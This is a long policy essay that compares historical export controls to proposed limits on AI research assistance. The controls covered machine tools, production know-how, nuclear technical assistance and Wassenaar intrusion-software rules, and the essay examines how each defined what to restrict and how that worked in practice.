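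Watts and colleagues recommended relaxing export controls for machines whose accuracy was widely available elsewhere and adding an accuracy limit to the international list, so that it would no longer cover every five-axis mill. They preferred to measure accuracy throughout a machine's working space, but the industry had not widely adopted a standard for this, so regulators had to settle for a property that manufacturers already knew how to measure consistently.

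The report also found that the Siemens 840D was the controller both Western and Chinese manufacturers used most often. A Chinese company might build the frame and motors but still depend on a German computer to coordinate the axes. Watts and colleagues knew of no foreign controller manufacturers that restricted the re-export of Chinese machines containing their products. Restricting the controller might have been more effective than restricting the whole machine, at least until Chinese companies could replace it, and several were already making their own.

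Research on Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 suggests that the choice of suppliers still matters. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that Chinese shipments of numerically controlled machine tools to Russia had grown about tenfold since the invasion. Controls had cut Russia off from many of its former suppliers, but it could still buy machine tools. The increase doesn't show that the new machines are as good as the ones they replaced. Rhodus Intelligence, a research group that studied Russian missile factories in 2024, found that the factories relied heavily on Western machines, many of them bought before the war. New export controls can't remove those machines, but they can make them harder to repair and replace.

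Foreign availability has a counterpart in AI, since users whom Claude refuses can turn to a competitor's model or a free one.

### Delay, cost and inspection

Export controls also burden honest companies. From 2001 to 2007, the United States received 217 licence applications for five-axis mills and grinders. It approved 184, refused three and returned 30, mostly because information was missing. A licence for China took about three and a half months on average, while Swiss companies generally waited two to four weeks for theirs. American manufacturers estimated that the controls had cost them $95.8 million in sales between 2005 and 2008, but they had an interest in a high figure, and a single company accounted for $65 million of it.

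There were three refusals in seven years, but licensing probably also deters some buyers from applying because they expect questions they can't answer. The number of refusals can't show how much the system deterred, since it would also be low if nearly every buyer was harmless. Data on licence use are no clearer. Exporters used only 23 percent of the licences they received between 2004 and 2007, but one company held 90 of the 148 licences and used six. Without that company the share was 48 percent, about the same as for other goods.

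The better argument for the controls is that they cause delay. A country that can't buy a suitable machine has to develop one, accept a less precise one or pay a smuggler, and each option takes time or money. If the Pentagon was even partly right about the Toshiba machines, an honest licence application could have delayed better Soviet propellers by several years. A state that delays an opponent's programme can use the time to improve its own defences, even if the opponent eventually succeeds.

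Delay is easier to achieve with machines than with software or advice. Engineers from Japan and Norway returned to the Soviet Union six times over 18 months to install the first four Toshiba machines, and the contracts included five years of service and spare parts. Every visit and shipment gave somebody a chance to notice the fraud, and it was apparently an employee of the trading company who finally reported it to CoCom. A programmer who gets a corrected training script from an AI can use it at once and may never need to ask again. (Knowledge can escape with a machine too. Soviet technicians watched the installation at one shipyard by day and reproduced it nearby at night.)

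A manufacturer can keep some control over a machine after delivery. By 2009 several companies, including the Japanese manufacturers Mori Seiki and Yamazaki Mazak, were fitting sensors that disable a machine if somebody moves it. This makes it harder for a buyer to declare that a machine is for a car factory and then move it to a missile plant. An AI company can close a user's account, but it has no similar way to disable an answer the user has already copied.

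A relocation sensor wouldn't have helped with Matrix Churchill, though, because a machine can make shell fuses without leaving the factory named on its licence. Detecting that requires knowing what the machine is cutting. Many controllers connect to the internet for maintenance, and manufacturers can use the connection to check what their customers are making, but customers can disconnect the machine. Most of the US government users that Watts and colleagues surveyed kept their machines offline to protect their designs, and a foreign munitions factory would have at least as much reason to do so.

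## Export controls on production know-how

Officials can't measure the knowledge of how to build a machine tool or inspect it at a port, as they can with the tool itself. A country that gains this knowledge can make its own machines instead of importing them. The United States has long controlled some technical information as well as products, and in the 1970s its defence advisers argued that the information mattered more. Controls on know-how are a closer precedent for limits on AI research assistance than controls on machines are, because an AI assistant mostly supplies information and advice.

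### The Bucy Report

The advisers made their case in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy Report after J. Fred Bucy, the Texas Instruments executive who chaired the task force. The members studied four industries: airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. In all four, they concluded that design and manufacturing know-how, or "the detail of how to do things", did far more for a country's military strength than applied research and mattered more than most finished products.

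A country that buys 1,000 advanced chips has to go back to the seller for more. If the seller's engineers teach it to make the chips, it can produce as many as it likes and use the experience to design better ones. The task force doubted that a buyer could learn this by taking chips apart, because reverse engineering rarely revealed how a manufacturer currently designed and made its products. It also stressed that releasing know-how cannot be undone.

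The task force wanted officials to concentrate on three kinds of export. The most important was a body of design and manufacturing knowledge that came with extensive teaching. Although the policy centred on know-how, it also covered "keystone" equipment, meaning a machine that completes a production line when everything else on the line is general-purpose. The third kind was a product sold with detailed instructions for operating, applying or maintaining it.

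The task force then ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by how well they worked. Methods ranked higher the more active the supplier was. Turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run, came at the top, and trade exhibits came at the bottom. Licences appeared in three places. A licence with extensive teaching ranked near the top, but a patent licence alone ranked near the bottom, because it gives a company the right to make something without showing it how.

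In an active transfer, the supplier and the recipient keep in touch, often for years. The recipient asks for something specific, tries it, learns from the result and asks again. Engineers use AI assistants in much the same way to debug a training run. Readers of a paper on training across many chips have to work out how it applies to their project, whereas an assistant can examine their code and error messages. By the task force's standard, an assistant would deserve more scrutiny than the paper even if both contained the same facts. But the task force was mainly worried about companies passing on methods that few others had, which doesn't describe an assistant explaining a common bug.

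The task force also had a rule for which technology to withhold. Officials should refuse an export that would give the recipient a "revolutionary" advance, one it could not soon make by itself, but could approve an export that offered only an "evolutionary" advance. For example, if a country would reach a given level of chipmaking within a year anyway, refusing to help would delay it only slightly. To apply this rule, officials have to know what the country's factories can do now and how fast they are improving. The task force thought people in the industry could judge this with help from the intelligence agencies, which seems optimistic for a closed society like the Soviet Union.

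It considered buyers' promises about end use unreliable. The government relied on sellers to report their customers' violations, but a seller who did so might lose the customer. Even an honest promise gives little protection when the export is know-how, because an engineer who has learned to make civilian chips can use the same knowledge in a later military job.

The task force wanted much lighter control of ordinary product sales in exchange for tighter control of active transfers. Officials were receiving more than 200 licence requests a day and seemed to give them all equal attention. The companies represented on the task force could expect to sell more under lighter control. But some of them could also have earned money by licensing know-how and building factories abroad, so self-interest doesn't explain the whole argument.

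### The list that few officials used

The U.S. Congress wrote much of this into law in the *Export Administration Act of 1979*. It required the Secretary of Defense to list militarily critical technologies, with priority for the task force's three kinds of export, and to make the list specific enough to guide any official who decided on licences. Congress also shared the task force's doubts about promises, and told officials not to write regulations that assumed they could devise effective safeguards against military use.

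The Defense Department drew up the first Militarily Critical Technologies List in 1980 and kept it secret. In November 1984 it published a version that left out the military reasons for each item. Halloran (1984) reported in *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs* that the largest part was 20 categories of know-how, covering semiconductors, undersea systems and artificial intelligence.

By 1987 the complete list was a classified document of 800 pages, according to the National Academies' study *Balancing the National Interest*. The control list that exporters of civilian goods had to follow contained 240 entries on 128 pages, according to the study's chapter *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. The 800 pages included justifications, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but an official with many applications to review could hardly have consulted the document for each one.

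The panel thought the Bucy criteria had "strong theoretical appeal" but were extremely difficult to apply. People disagreed widely about what counted as "critical", "revolutionary" or "keystone". This is plausible because an engineer can call almost any step critical if the product fails without it. The panel also complained that the list didn't rank its items by importance, and that its compilers had not been required to consider whether a technology was available abroad or whether anyone could enforce a control on it.

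The Bucy task force had wanted officials to control fewer things more carefully. Instead, the Defense Department began using the list to justify new restrictions. It was moving to limit access to unclassified data from research it had funded, if the data fell into a listed category. The panel accepted that the department could control data from its own sensitive projects, but feared that such a broad list would disrupt ordinary scientific communication.

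The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Defense Technologies* (2006) that neither the Commerce Department nor the Defense Department's own export control office used the list for licensing decisions. Officials considered it too broad and too old. Each section was supposed to be revised every four years, but nine of the 20 had not been updated in ten. The list still included some microprocessors at performance levels that Commerce no longer controlled. In 1996 the Air Force had told its staff to rely on the list only as a sort of dictionary.

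The process for checking the list was hardly better. The department asked 20 of its offices to review proposed changes, and GAO interviewed 19 of them. Of those, eight said they lacked the necessary expertise and five said they never commented. The programme's managers treated silence after 30 days as agreement, and told GAO that the process was working well because reviewers rarely had comments.

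GAO had reported similar complaints about vagueness in 1982, so neglect can't be the only explanation. By the time GAO published *Protecting Defense Technologies* in 2013, the programme had updated every section of the list at least once, added a search engine, and then stopped making updates. According to the summary in DefenceTalk's *DOD Assessment Needed to Determine Requirement for Critical Technologies List*, officials took the public version off the internet and still didn't use the list for export decisions.

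The officials who ignored the list mostly decided know-how cases by asking technical experts about each one. This probably led to better decisions than following an old list, but exporters couldn't predict them. A company that restricts AI research faces a similar choice. It can publish a list of forbidden topics, which will grow and go out of date, or rely on judgements that users can't foresee.

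### Knowledge that a controlled product requires

The Commerce Department first decides which products to control, using measurable limits where it can. It then controls some of the information about those products.

In the 1980s, export controls defined technical data broadly, as information "that can be used, or adapted for use" in making or using things, according to a National Academies panel. Taken literally, this covers a school physics textbook. In practice, a general licence let anyone share published information without applying for permission, and another covered most companies' private data if it was going to friendly countries.

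The department's Export Administration Regulations now divide a product's life into three stages. "Development" covers everything before regular manufacture, such as design, research and prototype testing. "Production" covers manufacture, assembly, inspection and quality control. "Use" covers operating and maintaining the product. Entries on the control list differ in which of these stages they cover.

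Information about a controlled product usually needs a licence only if it counts as "required". The regulations limit this term to the portion of the information that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. Knowledge that a manufacturer would also need to make a similar product below the limit doesn't count.

Suppose a company writes a manual for building a small five-axis mill with a repeatability of 0.8 micrometres, just under the international limit of 0.9. A competent factory that follows the whole manual except the chapter on guide rails and bearings builds a mill with a repeatability of 1.3 micrometres.

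| Part of the manual | Is it "required" for the 0.8-micrometre mill? |
|---|---|
| Electrical safety and general metalworking | No, because every mill needs it |
| Assembly of the frame and motors | No, because on its own it gives a mill outside the limit |
| Finishing the guide rails and matching the bearings | Yes, because it takes the mill from 1.3 to 0.8 |

The company could remove the chapter on rails and bearings and send the rest abroad without a licence under this entry, though the separate nuclear entry might still cover the chapter on assembly. Under the regulations, several products may share required knowledge, so the chapter on rails and bearings would stay controlled even though it would also improve an uncontrolled mill.

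This is a much better test than asking whether knowledge is "critical", since it gives an engineer a technical question to answer. But it's harder to apply when several techniques contribute. The regulations give the example of a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Technologies A, B and C together reach only 399 megahertz, and adding D and E brings the product up to the limit, so only D and E are "required".

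Suppose that three finishing techniques each improve the 1.3-micrometre mill by 0.2 micrometres. Any two of them bring it to 0.9, which is inside the limit, so the factory can do without any one of them. If the factory already knows one technique, either of the others will bring the mill inside the limit, but if it knows none, a single technique won't. The answer seems to depend on what the recipient already knows, which the exporter may not know.

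A "required" test for AI research would first need a controlled product with a measurable limit. If the limit were 10²⁶ training operations, the fix for the script that freezes on 64 chips would not count as required, because models far below the limit need it too. A technique useful only for keeping tens of thousands of chips working together probably would. This test would leave most students unrestricted and would be far narrower than a restriction on all infrastructure for training across many chips. A frontier laboratory with the same bug would also get its answer, because the test deliberately allows general knowledge regardless of who asks for it.

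The test helps much less if the aim is to prevent models with weak safeguards. The property to control is then the absence of safeguards, and the knowledge peculiarly responsible for it is how to remove them from a model that has them. Someone who trains a model from scratch doesn't need that knowledge, because they can leave out the safety training.

### Deemed exports and the word "and"

If a company in Ohio explains a controlled process to a visiting Chinese engineer, US law treats the conversation as an export to China. This is called a deemed export, and it can also happen when a visitor looks closely at equipment. The rule exists because visitors may take what they learn back home. It doesn't apply to permanent residents of the United States or to refugees with protected status.

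The Commerce Department's inspector general thought the rule had serious gaps. The office's 2004 report, *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology*, counted about 846 applications for deemed exports among the 12,446 export applications in the 2003 financial year. The department approved 777 of the deemed export applications and rejected nine. Four companies submitted more than 60 percent of them, which suggests that many other organisations either had no controlled technology or didn't realise they needed a licence. The department also didn't check whether licence holders obeyed the conditions of their licences, such as keeping a foreign employee away from defence contracts.

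One of the gaps came from the word "and" in the regulations' definition of "use", which was "operation, installation (including on-site installation), maintenance (checking), repair, overhaul, and refurbishing". Some of the department's licensing officials took it to mean that information counted as "use" technology only if it covered all six activities. The inspector general objected that one person would rarely do all six, so the rule would hardly ever apply to a visitor or student. He wanted to replace "and" with "or".

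Six activities can be combined in 63 ways, counting each activity on its own. If the rule joins them with "or", all 63 combinations could need a licence, whereas with "and" only the combination of all six could, so the dispute concerned almost the entire scope of the rule.

The inspector general's staff had found a controlled five-axis machine tool at a laboratory of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government research agency. About 45 foreign guest researchers worked at the laboratory at a time, and it was unclear which of them had access to the machine or its manual. If the definition had used "or", anyone who learned to run the machine from its manual might have needed a licence. Senior officials at the department's Bureau of Industry and Security agreed in 2004 that the definition should read "and/or".

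The Bureau of Industry and Security (2005) asked for public comments the following March and received 311, including 88 from academic institutions. In its *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report*, the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association that then represented 160 research universities and affiliated institutions, had already called the use of controlled equipment the most immediate problem. Many commenters feared that a foreign student would need a licence just to operate a laboratory instrument. They also pointed out that the inspector general had found no case of anyone illegally transferring "use" technology.

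The critics' evidence was also thin. Many critics gave the number of foreigners at their institutions, but few said how many pieces of equipment the change would affect, so nobody could estimate the number of extra licences. Some companies had always read the definition as saying "or" and expected little to change. This suggests that some businesses could operate under the stricter rule, though a company with a legal department and a few controlled machines is in a very different position from a university.

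The bureau dropped the proposal in May 2006. Physics Today's *Proposed export restrictions withdrawn* (2006) attributed the decision to hundreds of letters of protest. The bureau confirmed in its Federal Register notice (2006) that all six activities had to be present and called this a "bright line rule". It explained that someone who could do all six would know enough to copy or improve the equipment. The definition dated from the Cold War, when CoCom's members worried about communist countries reverse-engineering Western products.

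The bureau was probably right that joining the six activities in the definition of "use" with "or" would have covered too much. A student who learns which buttons to press on a five-axis mill learns almost nothing about how to build one. But the "and" makes the definition very easy to avoid. A company could teach a visitor to operate, install, maintain, repair and overhaul a machine, and stay outside the definition by leaving out refurbishing. The visitor would still learn most of what the bureau was worried about. The bureau's explanation is also somewhat at odds with the Bucy Report, which argued that reverse engineering rarely worked.

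A more sensible rule might name the activities that matter for each product, since overhauling a jet engine teaches a mechanic far more about its design than starting it does. The Commerce Department later moved part of the way towards this when it took over less sensitive military equipment from the State Department's list, from 2013 onwards. It wrote the activities into the individual entries and joined them with "or", so any one of them is enough for the controls to apply to those items. The stricter wording does less harm there because few universities train students on equipment such as armoured vehicles.

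Anthropic's description of frontier LLM development is similarly ambiguous about whether a little help with, say, chip design counts, or whether the help has to add up to something a developer could use to build a frontier model. A classifier that judges one message at a time fits the first reading better, while the reason for the restriction fits the second.

### Research meant for publication

Universities cared so much about "use" partly because most of their other work was already exempt. In 1985 President Reagan's government issued National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189, which protects fundamental research, defined as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Proprietary research and industrial development don't qualify, because companies usually keep the results to themselves. The inspector general summarised the policy as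 leaving fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and classifying anything that had to stay secret.

The export regulations contain a similar exemption, but it covers the results of research and not everything done to produce them. Suppose a university team that includes an Iranian doctoral student uses a controlled instrument to study metal fatigue. The team can publish its results without a licence. But if the manufacturer sends the team confidential design documents for the instrument, it may need a licence to show them to the student. The inspector general found that two government research agencies hadn't realised that controls could apply during fundamental research.

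Some universities argued that this contradicted NSDD-189, which forbids restrictions on conducting or reporting unclassified federally funded research. The bureau replied in the Federal Register that the directive exempts restrictions in "applicable U.S. statutes", and that these include the export control laws. That is a natural reading, but it means the directive gives researchers little protection against any control that Congress has authorised.

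The exemption is fairly easy to apply, because a research group usually knows whether it intends to publish. But it could put a laboratory that reviews its papers for sensitive material under stricter rules than one that doesn't. After the National Institute of Standards and Technology began reviewing all its papers this way before release, the inspector general warned that the agency might lose the exemption because its scientists were no longer free to publish as they pleased.

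An exemption for publication also has little to do with how dangerous the information is. A published method for stripping the safeguards from an AI model can reach far more people than one that a company keeps to itself. One argument for the exemption is that officials can't realistically control what anyone can read in a journal. Another, made by the National Academies panel, is that open communication had helped the United States develop both civilian and military technology faster. The panel considered Soviet access to useful information a real concern, but thought these benefits outweighed the risk.

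### Controlling assistance itself

Most of the Commerce Department's rules on know-how apply to particular information about particular products. American nuclear law more directly restricts people from helping. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Americans need authorisation to take part, even indirectly, in producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) abroad. Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the Department of Energy thoroughly revised in 2015, sets out the details. Ordinary power reactors produce plutonium as they run, so the rule covers a lot of civilian nuclear work.

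Part 810 covers technical data, such as blueprints and computer codes, and technical assistance, which it defines to include instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting. An American engineer who solves a problem at a foreign reactor by telephone may therefore need authorisation, even without sending any documents or equipment. The rules on arms exports similarly cover "defense services", which the National Academies panel described as including help and training in the design, manufacture, use or repair of military items. The United States later applied the same idea to Americans who support certain foreign chip plants.

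This approach avoids one weakness of the Bucy list, because officials only have to recognise that somebody is helping with a reactor, rather than write down every piece of knowledge that matters. It is also the closest of these rules to a limit on AI assistance, since both apply to the act of helping.

Part 810 doesn't apply to publicly available information or technology, or to the results of fundamental research, so an American can send a foreign engineer a textbook on reactor physics. The rule is less clear if the American reads ten public papers, works out which two apply to the engineer's reactor and explains what to do. Every fact in the explanation is public, but choosing and applying the facts is what a consultant does, so a regulator could reasonably treat the explanation as either public information or working knowledge.

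AI assistants would make this question much more common. The fix for the frozen training script is probably in the documentation of several free software packages, and an assistant only matches it to the problem. If tailored advice from public sources is exempt, a rule modelled on Part 810 would not restrict most everyday AI research help. If it isn't, the exemption for public information would be of little use to anyone who uses an assistant instead of a search engine.

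Whether a person needs specific approval under Part 810 depends largely on the destination. The Department of Energy lists the countries for which it has authorised most civilian nuclear assistance in advance, and assistance to any other country needs specific approval by default. Before 2015 the department instead listed the countries that needed specific approval, so assistance to a country that nobody had considered was allowed. The most sensitive work, such as enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel, needs specific approval for every country.

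Suppose a cooling pump keeps failing at a power reactor and the operator asks an American engineer for help. If the reactor is in Japan, which is on the list, the engineer can help and report the work to the department afterwards. If the reactor is in a country that isn't on the list, the engineer has to apply for permission and wait, although the pump and the advice are the same. The department then considers, among other things, whether the country has a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, whether it accepts international inspections and whether it could get comparable help elsewhere.

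Destination is a crude test, but it suits nuclear power quite well. The engineer always knows where the reactor is, and a government can't easily move it to a friendlier country after the engineer has left. The country's treaties and inspections are also some evidence of whether it will misuse the plutonium, so the test is somewhat related to the risk.

None of this carries over easily to AI. The Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying Claude's answers reached Claude through resellers, and their requests could have appeared to come from almost anywhere. No international inspectors visit AI developers to check their safeguards, so a developer's country is a much poorer guide to what the developer will do with a model. Destination can't distinguish the four possible senders of the frozen training script, since the student, the hospital, the safety researcher and the developer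 of the unsafeguarded model could all be in Boston.

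## Export controls on tools for making intrusion software

In December 2013, the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which also agree the international limits for machine tools, added controls related to spyware to their list of dual-use goods. The controls cover the software that people use to create, deliver and operate spyware, and the technical knowledge for developing it, but not the spyware itself. As a second-order control on software, this is one of the closest precedents for a limit on AI research. It went badly at first because programmers defend computers with many of the same tools that others use to break into them.

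### The companies the drafters had in mind

After the Arab Spring uprisings, journalists and researchers found that Western companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments. Korzak (2025), in *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls*, names Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team. According to a Carnegie Endowment article (2016), the Ethiopian government used Gamma's technology against a citizen in Maryland. Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, discovered this before the US government did.

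Existing export rules didn't cover some of these products, so Britain and France, which had faced criticism for allowing such sales, each proposed a new control. The French proposal covered equipment for monitoring whole networks and caused little argument. The British proposal covered "offensive cyber tools", according to a Privacy International article that IFEX (2013) republished, and became the entries on intrusion software.

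In *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, the computer scientist Collin Anderson compared the entries with the manuals and brochures for Gamma's FinFisher products. A police force that buys FinFisher gets several programs that work together.

| Program | What it does | On the 2013 list? |
|---|---|---|
| FinSpy | Runs secretly on the target's phone or computer and collects data | No |
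| FinFly Web | Builds fake websites that infect visitors with FinSpy | Yes, because it delivers intrusion software |
| FinSpy Master | Receives the data from infected devices | Yes, because it communicates with intrusion software |
| FinSpy Agent | Lets an officer configure FinSpy and read what it collects | Yes, because it operates intrusion software |

The controls leave out FinSpy itself, even though it is the only program that runs on the victim's phone. Antivirus companies and researchers constantly send each other samples of malicious software, and the drafters didn't want them to need a licence each time. The drafters explained this to Privacy International, which reported it in *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*. A researcher who finds FinSpy on a dissident's phone can therefore send it abroad for analysis without a licence. Gamma still needs a licence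 to export the servers and control panels, without which a police force has little use for FinSpy. Britain had done the reverse with Iraq, when it refused to sell shells but licensed the machines that could make them.

Anderson, writing for the digital rights group Access, thought such a control could badly hurt a few companies and almost nobody else. The companies said they sold only to governments. FinFisher cost at least €1,170 for each device a customer wanted to infect, while BlackShades, a spying program that anyone could buy, cost $40 for unlimited use. In Turkmenistan, one FinFisher product gave the authorities access to all the country's international internet traffic, which has no obvious innocent use.

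Government spyware also needs a lot of support. A 2010 contract for a customer in Oman included 45 days of work, such as analysing the network and training staff, followed by a year of updates. A supplier who visits and updates a system can notice if the customer moves it or gives it to somebody else. Anderson therefore expected less illegal resale than with most controlled goods.

### The definition, clause by clause

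Under the Wassenaar definition, intrusion software must be "specially designed or modified" to avoid monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". It must also either extract or change data, or modify the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program follows instructions from outside.

Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, and three co-authors criticized these clauses in detail in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement’s Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014). They argue that the clauses describe basic software engineering techniques and only one of their possible uses.

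One of the protective countermeasures is address space layout randomisation, which loads the parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where to find the function they want to hijack. Suppose a hospital's server has a security flaw but can't be switched off for repairs. An engineer can fix it while it runs, using software that searches the memory for the faulty function and redirects the program to a corrected version. This software defeats the randomisation and changes the execution path, so it arguably meets both halves of the definition.

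The clause about extracting or changing data barely narrows the definition, since almost every useful program does one or the other. The clause about the execution path depends on what is "standard", a word that means little for modern software. Bratus and colleagues point out that the Firefox browser has more than ten thousand add-ons that change how it runs. Most of them would fall outside the definition because they don't defeat any protection, so a better example is Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts the functions of other programs. Engineers use it to monitor and repair software, and criminals use it to hide malicious code.

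The drafters tried to protect ordinary work by exempting certain products, including debuggers, which programmers use to find mistakes. A debugger has a component that can stop another program at a chosen point and take control of it. Engineers often improve this component separately, without the windows and menus that make it a finished product. Bratus and colleagues feared that a judge might not count the component alone as a debugger, so it wouldn't be exempt. Because the definition describes techniques but the exemptions list finished products, new combinations of the same techniques aren't exempt.

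Controlling the tools for making intrusion software, rather than the software itself, creates another difficulty. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and some researchers build programs that find flaws and write exploits automatically. If a company has 1,000 known bugs and can't fix them all this month, it should probably start with the 12 for which such a program can write working exploits. The drafters meant to leave exploits off the list, but a program that writes them fits the entries' description of a tool that generates intrusion software.

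Bratus and colleagues add that programmers make progress by moving work from individual programs into tools that produce programs. A researcher might write ten exploits by hand and then a script that writes the eleventh. The script could need a licence even if none of the ten exploits did. It was therefore a mistake to assume that researchers would be safe if they could exchange samples, because they also need to exchange the tools. Similarly, AI engineers who have trained a few models by hand usually automate the next one.

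Reporting a flaw could also require a licence. Bratus told Engadget (*Weaponizing code*, 2015) that "exploits are proofs of vulnerabilities", and that without an exploit he can't claim a flaw exists. A researcher who reports a flaw to a foreign company may need to explain how the exploit gets past the computer's protections, and this explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The "required" test exempts general knowledge about controlled products, but it doesn't help much here because the explanation covers what makes the exploit work.

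Anderson read the same text much more narrowly. He thought that it didn't cover exploits or vulnerability research, and that publicly available software was exempt. That exemption would cover Metasploit, a popular tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they had meant to restrict commercial surveillance systems, not the exploits that researchers use. Anderson's reading fits that purpose better, but it relies on officials to show restraint. The words "specially designed" should help, since they exclude items that merely happen to be useful for intrusion. They would probably exclude a general-purpose AI model that can write exploits, though perhaps not one fine-tuned to do so. However, Privacy International noted that most countries had no definition of the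 term.

Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead, meaning software that sends people's data elsewhere without informed permission from them or from whoever runs the system. This definition is closer to what is wrong with spyware, and it would not cover the hospital's repair software. But they seem to have wanted to control such software directly, in which case the researcher with a copy of FinSpy might need a licence to send it to a colleague. The original drafters had taken care to avoid that problem.

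### The American proposal of 2015

The US government read the entries broadly. In *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It stated that the entries covered penetration-testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". Two months earlier, Anderson had urged governments not to read the text that way.

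The bureau also planned to refuse most applications for items with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a computer, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The maker doesn't know about a new flaw until somebody reports it, so this policy would have been strictest for the newest discoveries. Applicants might also have had to hand over parts of their source code.

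Suppose an engineer at a security company in Texas finds an unpublished flaw in a German firm's software. Under the proposal, the engineer might have needed a licence to email the details to Germany and, because of the rule on deemed exports, another to discuss them with an Indian colleague at the next desk. The bureau intended to treat some foreign business partners favourably and expected to issue broad licences. But an attacker who already knows about the flaw can use it while the engineer waits for a licence.

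The bureau received almost 300 comments. Many commenters thought the entries were too broad and described the technology wrongly, or objected to the burden on legitimate business. Many also feared that the control on technology for developing intrusion software could cripple research. Microsoft argued that licensing would slow the response to attacks. The bureau had tried to reassure people with a list of questions and answers, but Bratus (2015) replied that the list had not made the text narrower or clearer.

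Some of the control's supporters also objected. The Open Technology Institute (2015), with other civil-society groups and Anderson, described abuses that exported surveillance technology had made possible but criticised the rule as too broad. Privacy International had warned in 2013 that the definition might cover more products than the drafters intended. The argument was therefore less about whether to restrict Gamma than about whether a definition could cover its products without also covering those of security companies.

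In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) accepts that it is appealing to judge a technology by its technical features, without having to judge anyone's intent, but argues that this approach fails for software. That may be too sweeping, since the French entry on network surveillance listed several features that a product had to combine, and few people complained about it. Privacy International did complain that it would miss too much.

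### The changes of 2017

The US government dropped the proposal and went back to its Wassenaar partners. In 2016 it proposed entirely removing the control on technology for developing intrusion software, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The members kept that control but agreed to three changes, which they published in December 2017.

They changed the broad words "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control". A program that records captured malware's messages might count as communicating with it, but it doesn't send the malware commands. They also exempted software that only installs updates with the permission of the system's owner or administrator.

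The most important change for researchers was an exemption for technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response" with "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". The engineer in Texas can therefore send the German firm a full explanation of the flaw. If the engineer sells the same explanation to a spyware company in Germany, the exemption doesn't apply. The drafters had given up trying to separate these cases by technical content, so they used who receives the information and why.

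The exemption is still narrow. Researchers often discuss methods with colleagues who aren't fixing anything, and some commenters on the later American rule complained that the exemption didn't cover these discussions. The bureau replied in the Federal Register (2022) that many of the activities they mentioned didn't need a licence, and promised guidance instead of changing the text. The exemption also applies only to technology, so a tool that generates exploits can remain on the list even if its owner uses it purely for defence.

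### How the American exception combines four tests

The United States finally adopted the revised entries in October 2021, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021). The rule took effect in March 2022, and the bureau revised it that May. The rule created a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send listed items to most places without applying for a licence.

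Under the current text, the eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose. The exporter first checks whether the item is on the control list. An exception allows some exports of listed items without a license, but never to a small group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea. It also excludes most government users in a much longer list of countries. Private users face restrictions only in countries that the United States considers a national security concern or has placed under an arms embargo, such as China, and some of those users are exempt.

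Suppose an American company sells a penetration-testing tool that sends commands to intrusion software on the customer's own network.

| Customer | Can the company use the exception? |
|---|---|
| Private security firm in Israel | Yes |
| Israeli government ministry | No |
| Israel's national incident response team, to deal with an attack | Yes |
| Private software company in China, for routine testing | No |
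| The same Chinese company, as part of the response to a break-in | Yes |
| Bank or hospital in China | Yes |
| Any company in Iran | No |

In all these cases, the company loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the tool on a computer system without permission from the system's owner, operator or administrator. The 2013 definition had no such condition. A penetration test and a criminal break-in can involve the same tool and commands, and the main difference between them is permission.

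The condition, if read literally, also restricts the sales that the drafters wanted to restrict. Police who infect a suspect's phone don't have the suspect's permission, so a company that knowingly sells them spyware can't use the exception, even if the police are in a friendly country. The company has to apply for a licence, and officials can then consider how the police are likely to behave.

A similar condition would be harder to write for AI research. A penetration tester can show a contract with the owner of the network they attack. Nobody can give comparable permission for a new AI model, because the people it might harm don't know that anyone is building it.

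Under the exception, the many software companies that pay strangers for reporting flaws may now have to find out whether a stranger works for a government on the list. One commenter warned that this would discourage cooperation across borders. The bureau kept the requirement because foreign governments could otherwise get restricted tools through people acting for them. Both concerns seem justified, but a large company can make these checks much more easily than an independent researcher can.

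The bureau also closed a loophole in 2022. Products with certain encryption features fall under a different licence exception, which at first had no condition about permission. A company could have added encryption to an intrusion tool and exported it under that exception instead.

### Lost research, licences and the spyware trade

The clearest example of the original entries disrupting research comes from Japan. eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* reports that Hewlett-Packard's Zero Day Initiative withdrew its sponsorship of Pwn2Own in Tokyo, a contest in which researchers demonstrate new exploits, citing the difficulty of getting licences quickly enough. The disruption was real, but one contest can't show how many flaws went unreported because of the entries.

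Most other evidence is predictions about an American rule that never took effect. The European Union had put the 2013 entries into law fairly quickly. Korzak's account of what followed there mostly covers human rights and differences between national authorities, and describes no backlash from researchers like the one in the United States. European officials may have read the text as narrowly as Anderson hoped. Researchers may also have ignored the rules or quietly avoided some projects, which would be hard to detect.

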